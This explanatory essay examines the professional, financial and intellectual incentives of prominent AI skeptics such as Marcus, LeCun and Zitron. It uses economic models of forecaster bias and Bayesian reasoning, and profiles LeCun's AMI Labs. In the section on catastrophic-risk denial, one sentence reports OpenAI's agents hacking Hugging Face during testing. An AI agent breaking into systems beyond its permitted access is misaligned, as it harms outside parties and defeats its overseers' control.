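# Professional and commercial incentives of prominent AI skeptics

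## Who are the prominent AI skeptics, and what counts as an incentive?

An AI skeptic is someone publicly known for forecasting that current AI methods will fall short of their developers' expectations. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe skeptics as people who share little except doubt that AI will meet others' high hopes for it. The most prominent include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the writer Ed Zitron, the linguist Emily Bender, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the AI researcher François Chollet, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

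Arguments about the future of AI often turn into arguments about who profits from them. According to Fisher and Severini, the investor Marc Andreessen called some of the people who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists", meaning chief executives who would gain from rules that shut out competitors. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu reports hearing from many skeptics that everyone who takes AI seriously is a self-interested liar. Zitron's critics make the opposite complaint, that he has no money in the market and so no "skin in the game". He replies in *AI Is Slowing Down* (2026) that they cannot imagine anyone holding a position out of moral conviction.

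The fair question behind the insults is whether skeptics' careers, income, media role and earlier predictions push them toward pessimistic forecasts, and whether that push is as strong as the one on lab leaders (the heads and founders of the companies that build the most capable models).

### Language models, scaling and the state of AI

Most of the forecasts concern large language models. These models learn to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Developers then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Scaling means improving models by using more data, computing power and parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, several of whom later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, measured its effect in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that when data and computing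 power are not the bottleneck, prediction error falls roughly as $N^{-0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so each doubling of $N$ cuts the error by about 5 percent. In one sense, then, diminishing returns were part of the theory from the start. Skeptics and lab leaders disagree about how much ability each small gain in prediction brings, which the curve does not show.

As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, operating software on their own to pursue long tasks, and they often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. LeCun acknowledged in Seoul in October that language models do very well at coding and mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He added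 that nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. Predictions made in 2022 or 2024 that progress was about to stop were wrong, but progress could still stall later or reach a ceiling above present performance.

### Four claims that people run together

A limit forecast is a prediction that a given method will never reach a given ability. LeCun made one in November 2026 when, according to 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he argued that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. What such a forecast rules out depends on how it defines the method and the ability. The leading models already learn from images and from trial and error on tasks, as well as from text, so LeCun could be right about text alone and those models could still reach human-level intelligence.

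The ability being forecast is also hard to define. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labor was 2116. The dates are outdated, but a 69-year gap between two descriptions that sound so similar shows that "human-level" is too vague for a forecast that anyone could check.

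A stall forecast is a prediction that progress will slow sharply or stop for a time, so it needs a date and a measure. It is a separate claim from saying that a method has a limit, because a method with a limit can improve quickly for years before reaching it, and one without a limit can stall if chips, electricity or money run short. Zitron made a casual stall forecast in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), where he imagined what language models might do in a year and answered, "the same thing, I guess?"

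Forecasts of commercial failure are about revenue, prices and debt. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He starts from 190 gigawatts of planned data centers at $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, which comes to between $15 trillion and $19 trillion, though he prints a lower range. His calculation doesn't depend on what the models can do. Marcus also separates technical progress from financial return in *the great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). He allows that the models may be improving, but says they may still not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

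Both men know that timing is the weak point of such forecasts. Marcus concedes that valuations held up much longer than he expected. In *Premium* (2026), Zitron complains that anyone who calls a bubble early is told that being early is the same as being wrong.

The last claim, the denial of catastrophic risk, is that AI will not escape human control or kill people on a vast scale. Fisher and Severini treat whether AI will transform society as prior to whether it will do good or harm, and people who deny catastrophic risk do differ on that first question. Some think AI is too weak to be that dangerous, while others expect powerful AI and think engineers can manage it. LeCun is in the second group. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed leaky and badly designed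 test environments for recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The eight people combine these claims differently:

- Marcus forecasts limits, diminishing returns and commercial failure. He told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that scaling will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Yet he takes present dangers seriously: *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026) lists scams, disinformation and a wave of hacks, and in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) he asks for more than the companies' own rules.
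- LeCun combines a limit forecast for language models with the denial of catastrophic risk. He also warns, as Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reports, of a "big bubble explosion" unless the labs raise prices. He does expect AI to advance, by way of world models, systems that learn how their surroundings behave and use that to predict and plan; his company, AMI Labs, builds them.
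- Zitron mainly forecasts commercial failure, and grants that language models can speed up small pieces of work.
- Bender's best-known limit claim concerns understanding. With Alexander Koller she argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats talk of extinction as one more kind of hype.
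- Brooks looks at machines that must act in the physical world. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) he argued that robots cannot pick up skilled handling from video without data on touch, and that investors will lose a great deal of money finding this out.
- Chollet doubts the method and believes in the goal. In a 2024 remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, revived, he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, which makes sense only if some other route leads there.
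- Narayanan and Kapoor forecast neither a stall nor a crash. They expect, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they reject scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The journalist Casey Newton sorted the debate into two camps, those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and useless. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, an essay by a self-declared skeptic and friend of Marcus, objects that only the group around Zitron comes close to fitting the second description. The essay places Bender among scholars who see AI's power as significant and dangerous, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor moderates who like AI. It is sympathetic to the skeptics, but the forecasts above support its main point.

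Separating these claims matters for incentives because the same interest can push a person toward one and away from another. A founder with a rival method may gain if investors give up on language models, but loses if they give up on AI altogether.

### Interests and conflicts of interest

A forecaster's incentive is anything he or she stands to gain or lose by making one forecast rather than another. A financial interest is money that depends on what people believe or on what happens. A newsletter writer earns subscriptions from what readers believe now, whether or not the forecast later comes true, while someone who has bet against a company's shares needs the price to fall. Zitron's financial interest depends partly on what his audience believes, since he says in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* that his newsletter and podcast are now his business. Before assessing Zitron, Luu gives an unusually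 full disclosure: AI shares only through index funds, some early-stage investments with little AI among them, and no job at an AI lab or a supplier to one.

An intellectual interest is a stake in a theory, a research approach or an earlier public claim being right. Marcus reminded Hoffmann that he had coined the phrase about diminishing returns in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall*, and said everybody dismissed him at the time. Someone in that position could gain or lose professional standing depending on whether deep learning hits a wall, even if no money changes hands.

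The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare; for a forecaster, it would be accuracy. Because the definition concerns circumstances and risk, a person can have a conflict of interest and still judge well, and pointing out the conflict doesn't accuse them of dishonesty.

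Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that the term "conflict of interest" should apply only to financial interests. They point to substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage, from the choice of question to publication. They also argue that everyone who knows a subject has beliefs, training and a favorite theory, so a definition that included these would cover everybody and give people with financial ties an easy way to divert attention from them. Bero and Grundy would handle nonfinancial interests in other ways, such as bringing in people with different views.

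Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth took the opposite view in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018). They see no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial conflicts of interest, and they stress that the two are usually intertwined.

AI forecasting partly supports both sides. A competent researcher with no prior view on scaling would be hard to find, which is Bero and Grundy's point. But LeCun's theory and his company rest on the same idea, and nobody could say where his intellectual interest stops and his financial one starts. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's first funding round at a reported $1 billion. For a reader of forecasts, the label probably matters less than whether the interest is strong enough, and points consistently enough in one direction, to change what the person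 says.

### Three routes from an incentive to a forecast

Slanting means misreporting your own forecast for personal gain. For example, a columnist might privately think there is a 50% chance that AI will do most office work within ten years, but write that the chance is 5% because her subscribers cancel whenever she sounds impressed by a new model.

In motivated reasoning, a person sincerely comes to believe what suits him, without lying. For example, a researcher who has spent twenty years on a rival approach might read two studies of a new language model. He accepts the unfavorable one after glancing at the summary. He spends a weekend searching the favorable one for test questions that leaked into the training data, finds a few, and rejects the whole study. He then makes a forecast that he believes strongly enough to bet his savings on.

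Selection can skew which views the public hears without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose a television producer knows fifty researchers. Forty-five would say that progress has been fast and the future is hard to predict, while two have expected a crash since graduate school. The producer wants a lively segment, so she books one of the two every week. Both say what they honestly believe, but her viewers come away thinking that half the field expects a crash.

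Each route calls for different evidence. People who slant their statements say things in public that differ from what they believe, so the evidence would be in their private messages, anonymous survey answers or investments. People engaged in motivated reasoning believe what they say, so the signs are forecasts that shift after a new incentive appears, without new evidence to explain the change, and harsher scrutiny of unwelcome studies than of welcome ones of the same quality. Detecting selection requires comparing the people the media quote with people in the same field whom they don't quote, and investigating one skeptic's affairs can't replace that comparison.

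Dates also help. Marcus told Hoffmann about an experiment he published in 1998, in which he trained small neural networks to copy even numbers written in binary. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training examples never had a 1 in the last place. He concluded that such networks generalize well between their examples but poorly beyond them. He therefore held the technical core of his view more than two decades before ChatGPT created a large audience for it. The audience probably did not produce the view, and the timing fits selection well. He has also had a very long time to build up an intellectual interest.

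Incentives also leave a good deal of disagreement unexplained. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about how soon AGI will come. Coworkers share much of their financial interest, so it can hardly explain their disagreement, although it may still bias them all in the same direction.

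## How can an incentive change a forecast, and how should a reader correct for it?

Economists have studied this problem for decades, because forecasters of growth and inflation publish numbers that anyone can later compare with the outcome. Employers and audiences pay these forecasters for reputation and publicity as well as accuracy, although many economists assumed that forecasters report what they believe, since their living depends on being accurate. Two standard models of how reputation and publicity affect forecasts predict distortions in opposite directions.

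### Forecasting to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, consider a forecaster who wants her audience to think she has good information. She has some public knowledge that everybody shares, and private evidence that tends to be closer to the truth the more talented she is. The audience hears her forecast, sees the outcome, and then judges her talent.

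For example, suppose informed people generally expect AI to be able to run a company in 10 years, but a researcher's own experiments point to 20. If the two estimates are equally reliable, her honest forecast is the midpoint, 15 years. An audience that trusts her will work backward from 15 and conclude that her experiments pointed to 20. But she thinks the true answer is probably close to 15, so she expects a result of 20 to look about five years off. She would rather the audience believe her experiments pointed to 15, so she announces 12.5, which is closer to the consensus than her own estimate.

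Let $\mu$ be the public expectation, $s$ a forecaster's own evidence, and $w$ the weight that evidence deserves. Her honest forecast is $ws + (1-w)\mu$, and her shaded forecast is $w^2s + (1-w^2)\mu$. Since $w$ is less than 1, $w^2$ is smaller than $w$, so the shaded forecast gives her own evidence less weight.

This result depends on an audience that believes forecasts as stated. If the audience understands her motive, it will allow for the shading, which gives her a reason to shade differently, so no precise forecast remains credible. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own behavior alone, she can communicate only something rough, such as "later than most people think". Her forecast is then imprecise but not biased. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that a forecaster who privately knows she is good may exaggerate, because departing from the consensus is a way to show her skill.

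Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that everyone starts from the same public expectation, but people who follow AI don't. If their logic is extended to audiences with different expectations, a speaker would shift her forecast toward what her own evaluators already believe. A researcher whose colleagues expect rapid progress would therefore give a more optimistic forecast than a columnist whose subscribers expect a crash, even if both had seen the same evidence. Concern for reputation could make a skeptic sound more pessimistic than she is, but only if her audience was already skeptical.

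### Forecasting to win a share of a prize

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, start from publicity. Heavy users of forecasts follow each forecaster's record closely, but occasional users flock to whoever did best last time. Their model, with publicity as the only reward, assumes that:

1. All forecasters have the same information and agree on the probability of every outcome.
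2. Each of them knows what the others are predicting.
3. Those who predict the outcome correctly share a fixed prize equally, and everyone else gets nothing.

Suppose twenty AI forecasters are competing for a prize that is split equally among those who are right, and all of them privately give continued progress an 80% chance and a stall a 20% chance. If all twenty predict continued progress, each expects 0.8/20, or 4% of the prize. A forecaster who switches to predicting a stall will probably be wrong, but he keeps the whole prize if he is right, so he expects 20% of it. Each of the other nineteen expects 0.8/19, or about 4%.

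Others now have a reason to join him, and they keep doing so until four of the twenty predict a stall. Each of the four then expects 0.2/4 and each of the other sixteen expects 0.8/16, both of which equal 0.05. Nobody has a reason to switch after that, because a fifth pessimist would expect only 0.04 and a pessimist who went back would expect about 0.047.

The public would see sixteen optimists arguing with four pessimists, although all twenty hold exactly the same view. Laster and colleagues prove the general version: if $N$ forecasters care only about publicity and $f(x)$ is the probability they all give to outcome $x$, then the number who predict $x$ is

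$$n(x) = N f(x).$$

If fewer forecasters than this predicted some outcome, predicting it would pay better than average, and others would switch to it until the advantage disappeared.

Hearing one of the four forecasters predict a stall should not change anybody's mind, because only the count across all twenty carries information. Four predictions of a stall out of twenty would show that the forecasters think a stall has a 20% chance.

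Rewards for accuracy weaken the effect quickly. In the example, let every forecaster also pay a fine for a wrong prediction. A fine worth 9% of the prize cuts the number of pessimists from four to two, and a fine above about 27% removes them altogether. In the version Laster and colleagues use for numerical forecasts, the formula becomes

$$n(x) = \frac{P f(x)}{k + r x^2},$$

where $x$ is now the distance from the average expected outcome, $P$ is the value of the publicity, $r$ is how much employers reward accuracy relative to publicity, and $k$ adjusts the total to $N$. A larger $r$ draws forecasters in toward the middle. When employers differ, the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity end up at the extremes.

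The model explains extreme optimism as well as extreme pessimism. If everyone in the example instead gives a stall a 10% chance, continued progress 80%, and a sudden acceleration 10%, then two forecasters will predict a stall, sixteen will predict continued progress, and two will predict an acceleration. Anyone who uses the model to explain why some people forecast the end of AI progress must also use it to explain why others forecast superintelligence by next summer.

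The original example produces a surplus of pessimists only if the rewards are asymmetric. If a correct forecast of a stall got twice as much publicity as a correct forecast of progress, six or seven of the twenty would predict a stall instead of four. Whether pessimism about AI gets this extra publicity is an empirical question.

The model also fits AI commentary imperfectly, because its forecasters receive their prize after the outcome, while a newsletter writer gains subscriptions before it. A forecast that language models will never reach human-level intelligence has no set date on which its author could be proved wrong. If attention comes before the outcome, forecasters should spread out according to what audiences want to hear, and then readers can't infer what forecasters believe even from how many make each forecast.

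Some financial interests fall outside both models. Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave out what they call partisan forecasters, whose payoff depends on the investments people make after hearing them. A founder raising money for an alternative to language models, or for language models themselves, is partisan in this sense. A later review, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), combines reputation, competition and bias in a single framework, which probably better describes someone with a company, a theory and a media profile.

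### Do real forecasters behave this way?

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 firms gave the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Banks and industrial corporations, which presumably need accurate forecasts for their own planning, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, tended to stray furthest from it.

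Straying from the consensus made the firms' forecasts less accurate. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four firms beat it in the first ten years, and none of those four did again in the next nine.

This fits the publicity model, but overconfidence could also explain it. People who trust their own judgment too much may be more likely to start their own forecasting business, and they would then sincerely believe the unusual forecasts they publish. In that case the pattern would come from who starts these businesses, without anyone slanting their forecasts.

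Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, used a sharper test. A forecaster who wants to stand out should underuse public information and overuse her private information, while one who merely overreacts to news should overreact to both. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has about 40 participants each quarter, Gemmi and Valchev found that forecasters did underuse public information and overuse their own. The survey is anonymous, but participants submit the same numbers that they publish elsewhere under their names.

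Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same test on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts. The Fed keeps these confidential for five years, so its staff gain little by standing out, and the bias was absent. Gemmi and Valchev estimate from their full model that the forecasters' true disagreement is 20% to 80% smaller than what they publish.

This is the best evidence that competition for attention changes what forecasters say, but it probably doesn't explain all of their overreaction. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, by Tobias Broer and Alexandre Kohlhas, finds that people who do not call themselves professional forecasters also revise their forecasts too much. Those people presumably have less publicity to win, so part of the overreaction may be ordinary human error.

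Laboratory evidence for the reputation model is mixed. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, participants reported to evaluators, who compared each report with the actual outcome. As the theory implies, participants told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain, but the experiment also produced two patterns that standard theory does not predict.

Evidence that incentives push forecasts in one direction is weaker. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which Takatoshi Ito found that exchange-rate forecasters leaned toward outcomes that would benefit their employers. Ito could not tell whether they did so deliberately or through wishful thinking. In their own data on economic growth, Laster and colleagues found no significant lean toward optimism or pessimism in any industry except a miscellaneous group. The economic evidence therefore gives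 fairly good reason to expect incentives to exaggerate disagreement, but much weaker reason to expect them to make one group pessimistic and another optimistic. AI commentators may respond to incentives more strongly than these economists did, because hardly anyone scores the commentators' forecasts every year.

### When a correct forecast is a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments, and data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. If AI progress stalls in 2027, the people who predicted the stall may therefore look wiser than they are.

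*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane 2011) describes a study of survey forecasts that roughly 50 economists made between July 2002 and July 2005. The researchers counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall.

The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) also had the worst overall record in the survey. That economist's forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others, Denrell (2013) said in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with *Harvard Business Review*.

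Denrell's favorite example is Sung Won Sohn, a bank executive who correctly forecast high inflation for 2005 when most economists expected it to be low. Sohn had visited a jeans manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans, and inferred that people had money to spend. He ranked first in the survey, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

Careful forecasters consider all the available evidence, which seldom justifies predicting an extreme event because such events are rare. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's explanation that people who overreact to signals are more likely to predict one. Because they make more extreme forecasts, they also make more of the extreme forecasts that come true.

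Suppose that 90 out of 100 forecasters are careful and each predicts one crash in ten. The other ten are reckless and predict a crash every second year, whatever the evidence. When a crash comes, on average nine careful forecasters and five reckless ones will have predicted it. Someone who predicted the crash therefore has a 36% chance of being reckless, compared with 10% for a forecaster picked at random. The correct prediction is a reason for suspicion, although most of the people who made it were careful.

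The survey evidence has weaknesses. The blog Daily Speculations objected that three years of data is very little, and that Denrell and Fang's measure nearly guarantees their result. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between their measure of extreme forecasting and average error. The objection about the short period is good, especially since the most striking number concerns a single economist. The objection about the measure is partly right, because someone who often makes extreme forecasts will usually have large errors, almost by arithmetic. That is also the practical lesson, since audiences remember the hits and forget how many attempts produced them.

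Keohane applies this to the economist Nouriel Roubini, who correctly warned the International Monetary Fund in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March 2009 he predicted that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. Keohane chose these misses to make a point, so they show that a forecaster can be wrong after a famous success, but not how often Roubini was wrong. Keohane also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the experts most in demand made bolder and less accurate predictions.

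If people check forecasts only after a crash, someone who predicts a crash every year will always look right. Readers can correct for this by counting all of a person's forecasts, including the ones made in years without a crash. The same correction applies equally to someone who became famous by predicting a breakthrough.

### How far should a forecast move the reader?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will stall in the next three years, and then hears someone predict a stall. How much she should change her estimate depends on how many times more likely the speaker is to predict a stall when one is coming than when one isn't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio.

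Suppose an expert predicts a stall 80% of the time when one is coming and 20% of the time when none is, a ratio of 4. If 30 out of 100 possible futures contain a stall, the expert predicts it in 24 of them, and also predicts one in 14 of the 70 futures without a stall. Of these 38 predictions, 24 come true, so the reader's estimate should rise from 30% to about 63%.

A second speaker predicts a stall 95% of the time when one is coming and 85% of the time when none is, a ratio of only about 1.12. On average, this speaker predicts a stall in 88 of the 100 futures, and a stall occurs in 28.5 of those 88, so the reader should raise the estimated chance of a stall from 30% to about 32%.

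The general rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

| Speaker | Predicts a stall when one is coming | Predicts a stall when none is coming | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes, after a stall forecast | 30% becomes, if the speaker declines to forecast a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive expert | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% |
| Habitual pessimist | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 32% | 12.5% |
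| Speaker who always predicts a stall | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% | never happens |

An incentive to predict stalls raises the percentages in both middle columns toward 100, which brings the ratio down toward 1. At 1 the forecast is not evidence either way, so the reader stays at 30% and has no reason to go lower. A stall forecast would be evidence against a stall only if the speaker predicted stalls more often when none was coming, and a simple incentive to be gloomy doesn't produce that. So the money a skeptic makes by saying AI will fail, however much it is, is not evidence that AI will succeed.

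The last column of the table shows that when the habitual pessimist declines to predict a stall, the reader should lower her probability of one from 30% to 12.5%, almost as far as she would for the responsive expert. A reader who discounts a speaker's usual message should still give weight to an unusual one. For this reason, LeCun's acknowledgement that language models do very well at coding and mathematics is stronger evidence than the same statement from a company that sells them.

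A reader usually has to guess percentages like these, but a track record helps. AI progress has not stalled so far, so nobody can observe how reliably a given skeptic would foresee a stall. The skeptic's false alarms are observable, though, and they limit how high the likelihood ratio can be. If somebody predicts a stall 85% of the time when none is coming, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.85, or about 1.18, even if that person would predict every real stall. The reader's estimate could then rise to about 34% at most. For someone with a false alarm rate of 20%, the ratio cannot exceed 5.

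A reader who has a good record of a speaker's past forecasts should not make a further correction for the incentive, because the record already reflects its effect. Knowing the incentive is most useful when the speaker is new or the speaker's incentives have just changed.

A forecast has a ratio close to 1 if the speaker would have made it this year whatever the evidence, even if he is entirely sincere and held the same view long before it paid. Slanting, stubbornness and motivated reasoning give the same ratio if they make the speaker equally unresponsive to the evidence.

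Readers need a different correction for selection, because it can make a forecast worthless even when the speaker is honest and skilled. If all fifty researchers in the earlier television producer example are responsive experts with a ratio of 4, about ten will predict a stall even when none is coming. The producer can therefore always find a guest who predicts a stall, so a viewer learns nothing about AI from seeing that guest. The viewer would learn a great deal from knowing that forty of the fifty predict a stall.

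Ten forecasts from habitual pessimists may be worth little more than one, because people who write about AI read one another, cite the same few studies and often share an audience. If the ten pessimists had worked independently, their forecasts together would justify raising an estimate from 30% to about 57%.

### Arguments, data and the genetic fallacy

The discount applies to testimony, where the reader is relying on the speaker's word, but not to arguments or data she can check herself. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

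Readers can check some claims without considering the incentives of the people who made them. They can multiply the figures in Zitron's estimate of what planned data centers will cost and find that the result doesn't match the range he prints, without knowing how many subscribers he has. A programmer could repeat Marcus's 1998 experiment with binary numbers in an afternoon. Others can test the scaling laws by training models of different sizes and seeing whether the curve holds, whatever the people who measured them stand to gain.

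Most arguments contain some testimony. A reader can easily check Zitron's multiplication but not a claim that an unnamed insider has seen a company's accounts, so for that claim the reader has to judge the person who makes it. It helps to separate the steps of an argument and discount only those that rest on somebody's word.

Incentives also affect which true things a person chooses to report. Imagine a critic who gives a new model 100 puzzles, finds that it fails five, and publishes only those five. Each failure is real, and anyone can reproduce it. The failures show that the model still makes such mistakes, but they give a reader almost no information about how often. A company that publishes only its model's five best answers out of 100 creates the opposite problem. A reader can correct for either bias by asking for the other 95 results. Dismissing the published results because of who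 reported them would be the genetic fallacy.

Many readers lack the time and training to check a technical claim and must rely on someone who has both. The most informative checker is someone who would have preferred the opposite answer. For Zitron's calculation, that could be a data center investor who worked through it and accepted the result.

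## What do researchers with rival approaches gain if language models stall?

LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Brooks have each spent years on an approach to AI other than large language models, and each has founded or co-founded a company. Investors, students and officials ask people like them whether language models will keep improving, because few others know enough to give a useful answer. But the four also compete with language model companies for money and talent.

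### What a research approach is worth to the people who work on it

Researchers gain grants, students, citations, standing in the field and sometimes investors when other people believe in their approach. Money and students are scarce, so researchers with rival approaches compete for them. If a panel gives eight of its ten grants to language model projects, two are left for everyone else. Doctoral students want a subject that will still offer jobs in five years, so a rival laboratory can lose applicants to laboratories that work on language models long before anyone knows how far those models will go.

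Marcus complained to Hoffmann that venture capitalists only want to invest in language models and that there is "no oxygen left for anything else". Chollet also used the oxygen metaphor on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who writes that funding has gone almost exclusively to pure neural networks and that corporate money shaped careers on both sides of the dispute. Hao considers the loss of alternatives a problem whether or not Marcus is right about his own approach.

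The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called investment in classical AI a potential disaster, and in the same essay Marcus attributes some of this hostility to "a scrabbling over funding". Competition for funding could also explain Marcus's own view of scaling.

A researcher's citations and standing depend less on whether language models stall. People who build these models cite their critics, and a researcher can gain a great deal of standing when they adopt her idea.

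A startup depends on the rival's failure most directly, because it usually has little else to sell at first. Let $q$ be the chance that language models fail to reach human-level AI first, $r$ the chance that the startup's method then works, and $G$ the value of the company if it does. Ignoring the wait, the startup is worth roughly

$$V = q \times r \times G.$$

With $r$ at 10% and $G$ at \$200 billion, investors who put $q$ at 20% would value the startup at \$4 billion. If its founder persuades them that $q$ is 60%, their valuation triples to \$12 billion.

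Investors also care how long they must wait. If they want a return of 20% a year, that \$12 billion is worth about \$4.8 billion today when the payoff is five years off, and only about \$0.8 billion when it is fifteen years off. A founder who convinces them that human-level AI is distant by every route loses most of what he gained by arguing against language models. His stake therefore gives him a reason to predict that language models won't reach human-level AI, but discourages him from predicting that it is far off.

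### Yann LeCun and AMI Labs

LeCun has two main technical arguments. The first concerns the way a language model writes, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In talks from 2023 onward he assumed that each token has some chance $e$ of taking the answer off track with no way back, so that the chance of a correct answer $n$ tokens long is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With a per-token error rate $e$ of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. The weak assumption is that a model can't recover from an error. Developers now train models to check and correct their work, and a model whose errors accumulated this way could not finish a day's programming.

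His second argument, about data, has held up better. Dina reports that LeCun told a Paris conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He had posted the arithmetic in March 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million nerve fibers from the eyes carry perhaps ten bytes a second each. That comes to about $10^{15}$ bytes, some fifty times the text used to train a large model at that time. Critics answer that most of what a child sees is repetitive, and that people born blind are no less intelligent. LeCun replies that a system can learn from repetitive data because one part of the data predicts another. His world models would predict a summary of what happens next (the glass will fall off the table) and ignore details that nobody could predict, such as every reflection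 on the way down.

Yann LeCun's startup AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, was less than three months old when it raised \$1.03 billion in March, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors valued it at \$3.5 billion before the investment, so they bought about 23% of a company worth \$4.53 billion on paper. Each 1% LeCun owns was worth about \$45 million at that valuation. Fortune (2025) described the company as having no revenue, so the valuation rested on what investors believed about its people and its method. Cyprus Mail (2026) called the financing a test of LeCun's belief that language models fall short.

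AMI's investors include Nvidia and Samsung, which sell chips to the companies that build language models. They would lose far more if the language model business collapsed than they could make on AMI in the short run, so their investment looks more like a hedge than a bet against language models. LeCun has warned of a bubble even though a crash would leave his own backers short of money. Constantin reported the warning under a headline adding that he is "also selling the alternative".

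His view predates the company by years. He promoted predictive learning, which his current program grew out of, in a 2016 conference keynote. In October 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, he wrote on Facebook that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* set out his alternative in June 2022. That August, in *AI and the Limits of Language*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. ChatGPT came out three months later, and he founded AMI Labs more than three years later.

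Marcus quotes LeCun mocking, in May 2022, the idea that AI was hitting a wall, and says this was "a few months before he turned against LLMs". The October 2020 post shows that LeCun had turned earlier. His own alternative to language models is also deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, so he could consistently doubt language models while rejecting Marcus's claim about deep learning.

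LeCun held the view while at Meta, but reports that he did so against his employer's interest need some qualification. In the Financial Times' *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence* (2024), he said that such models would never reason and plan as people do. He was still Meta's chief AI scientist when he said, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, that he considered them a dead end only for reaching human-level AI. As head of Meta's AI research group, he had overseen the development of the company's Llama language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026), so he was publicly doubting the long-term prospects of something his own group had built.

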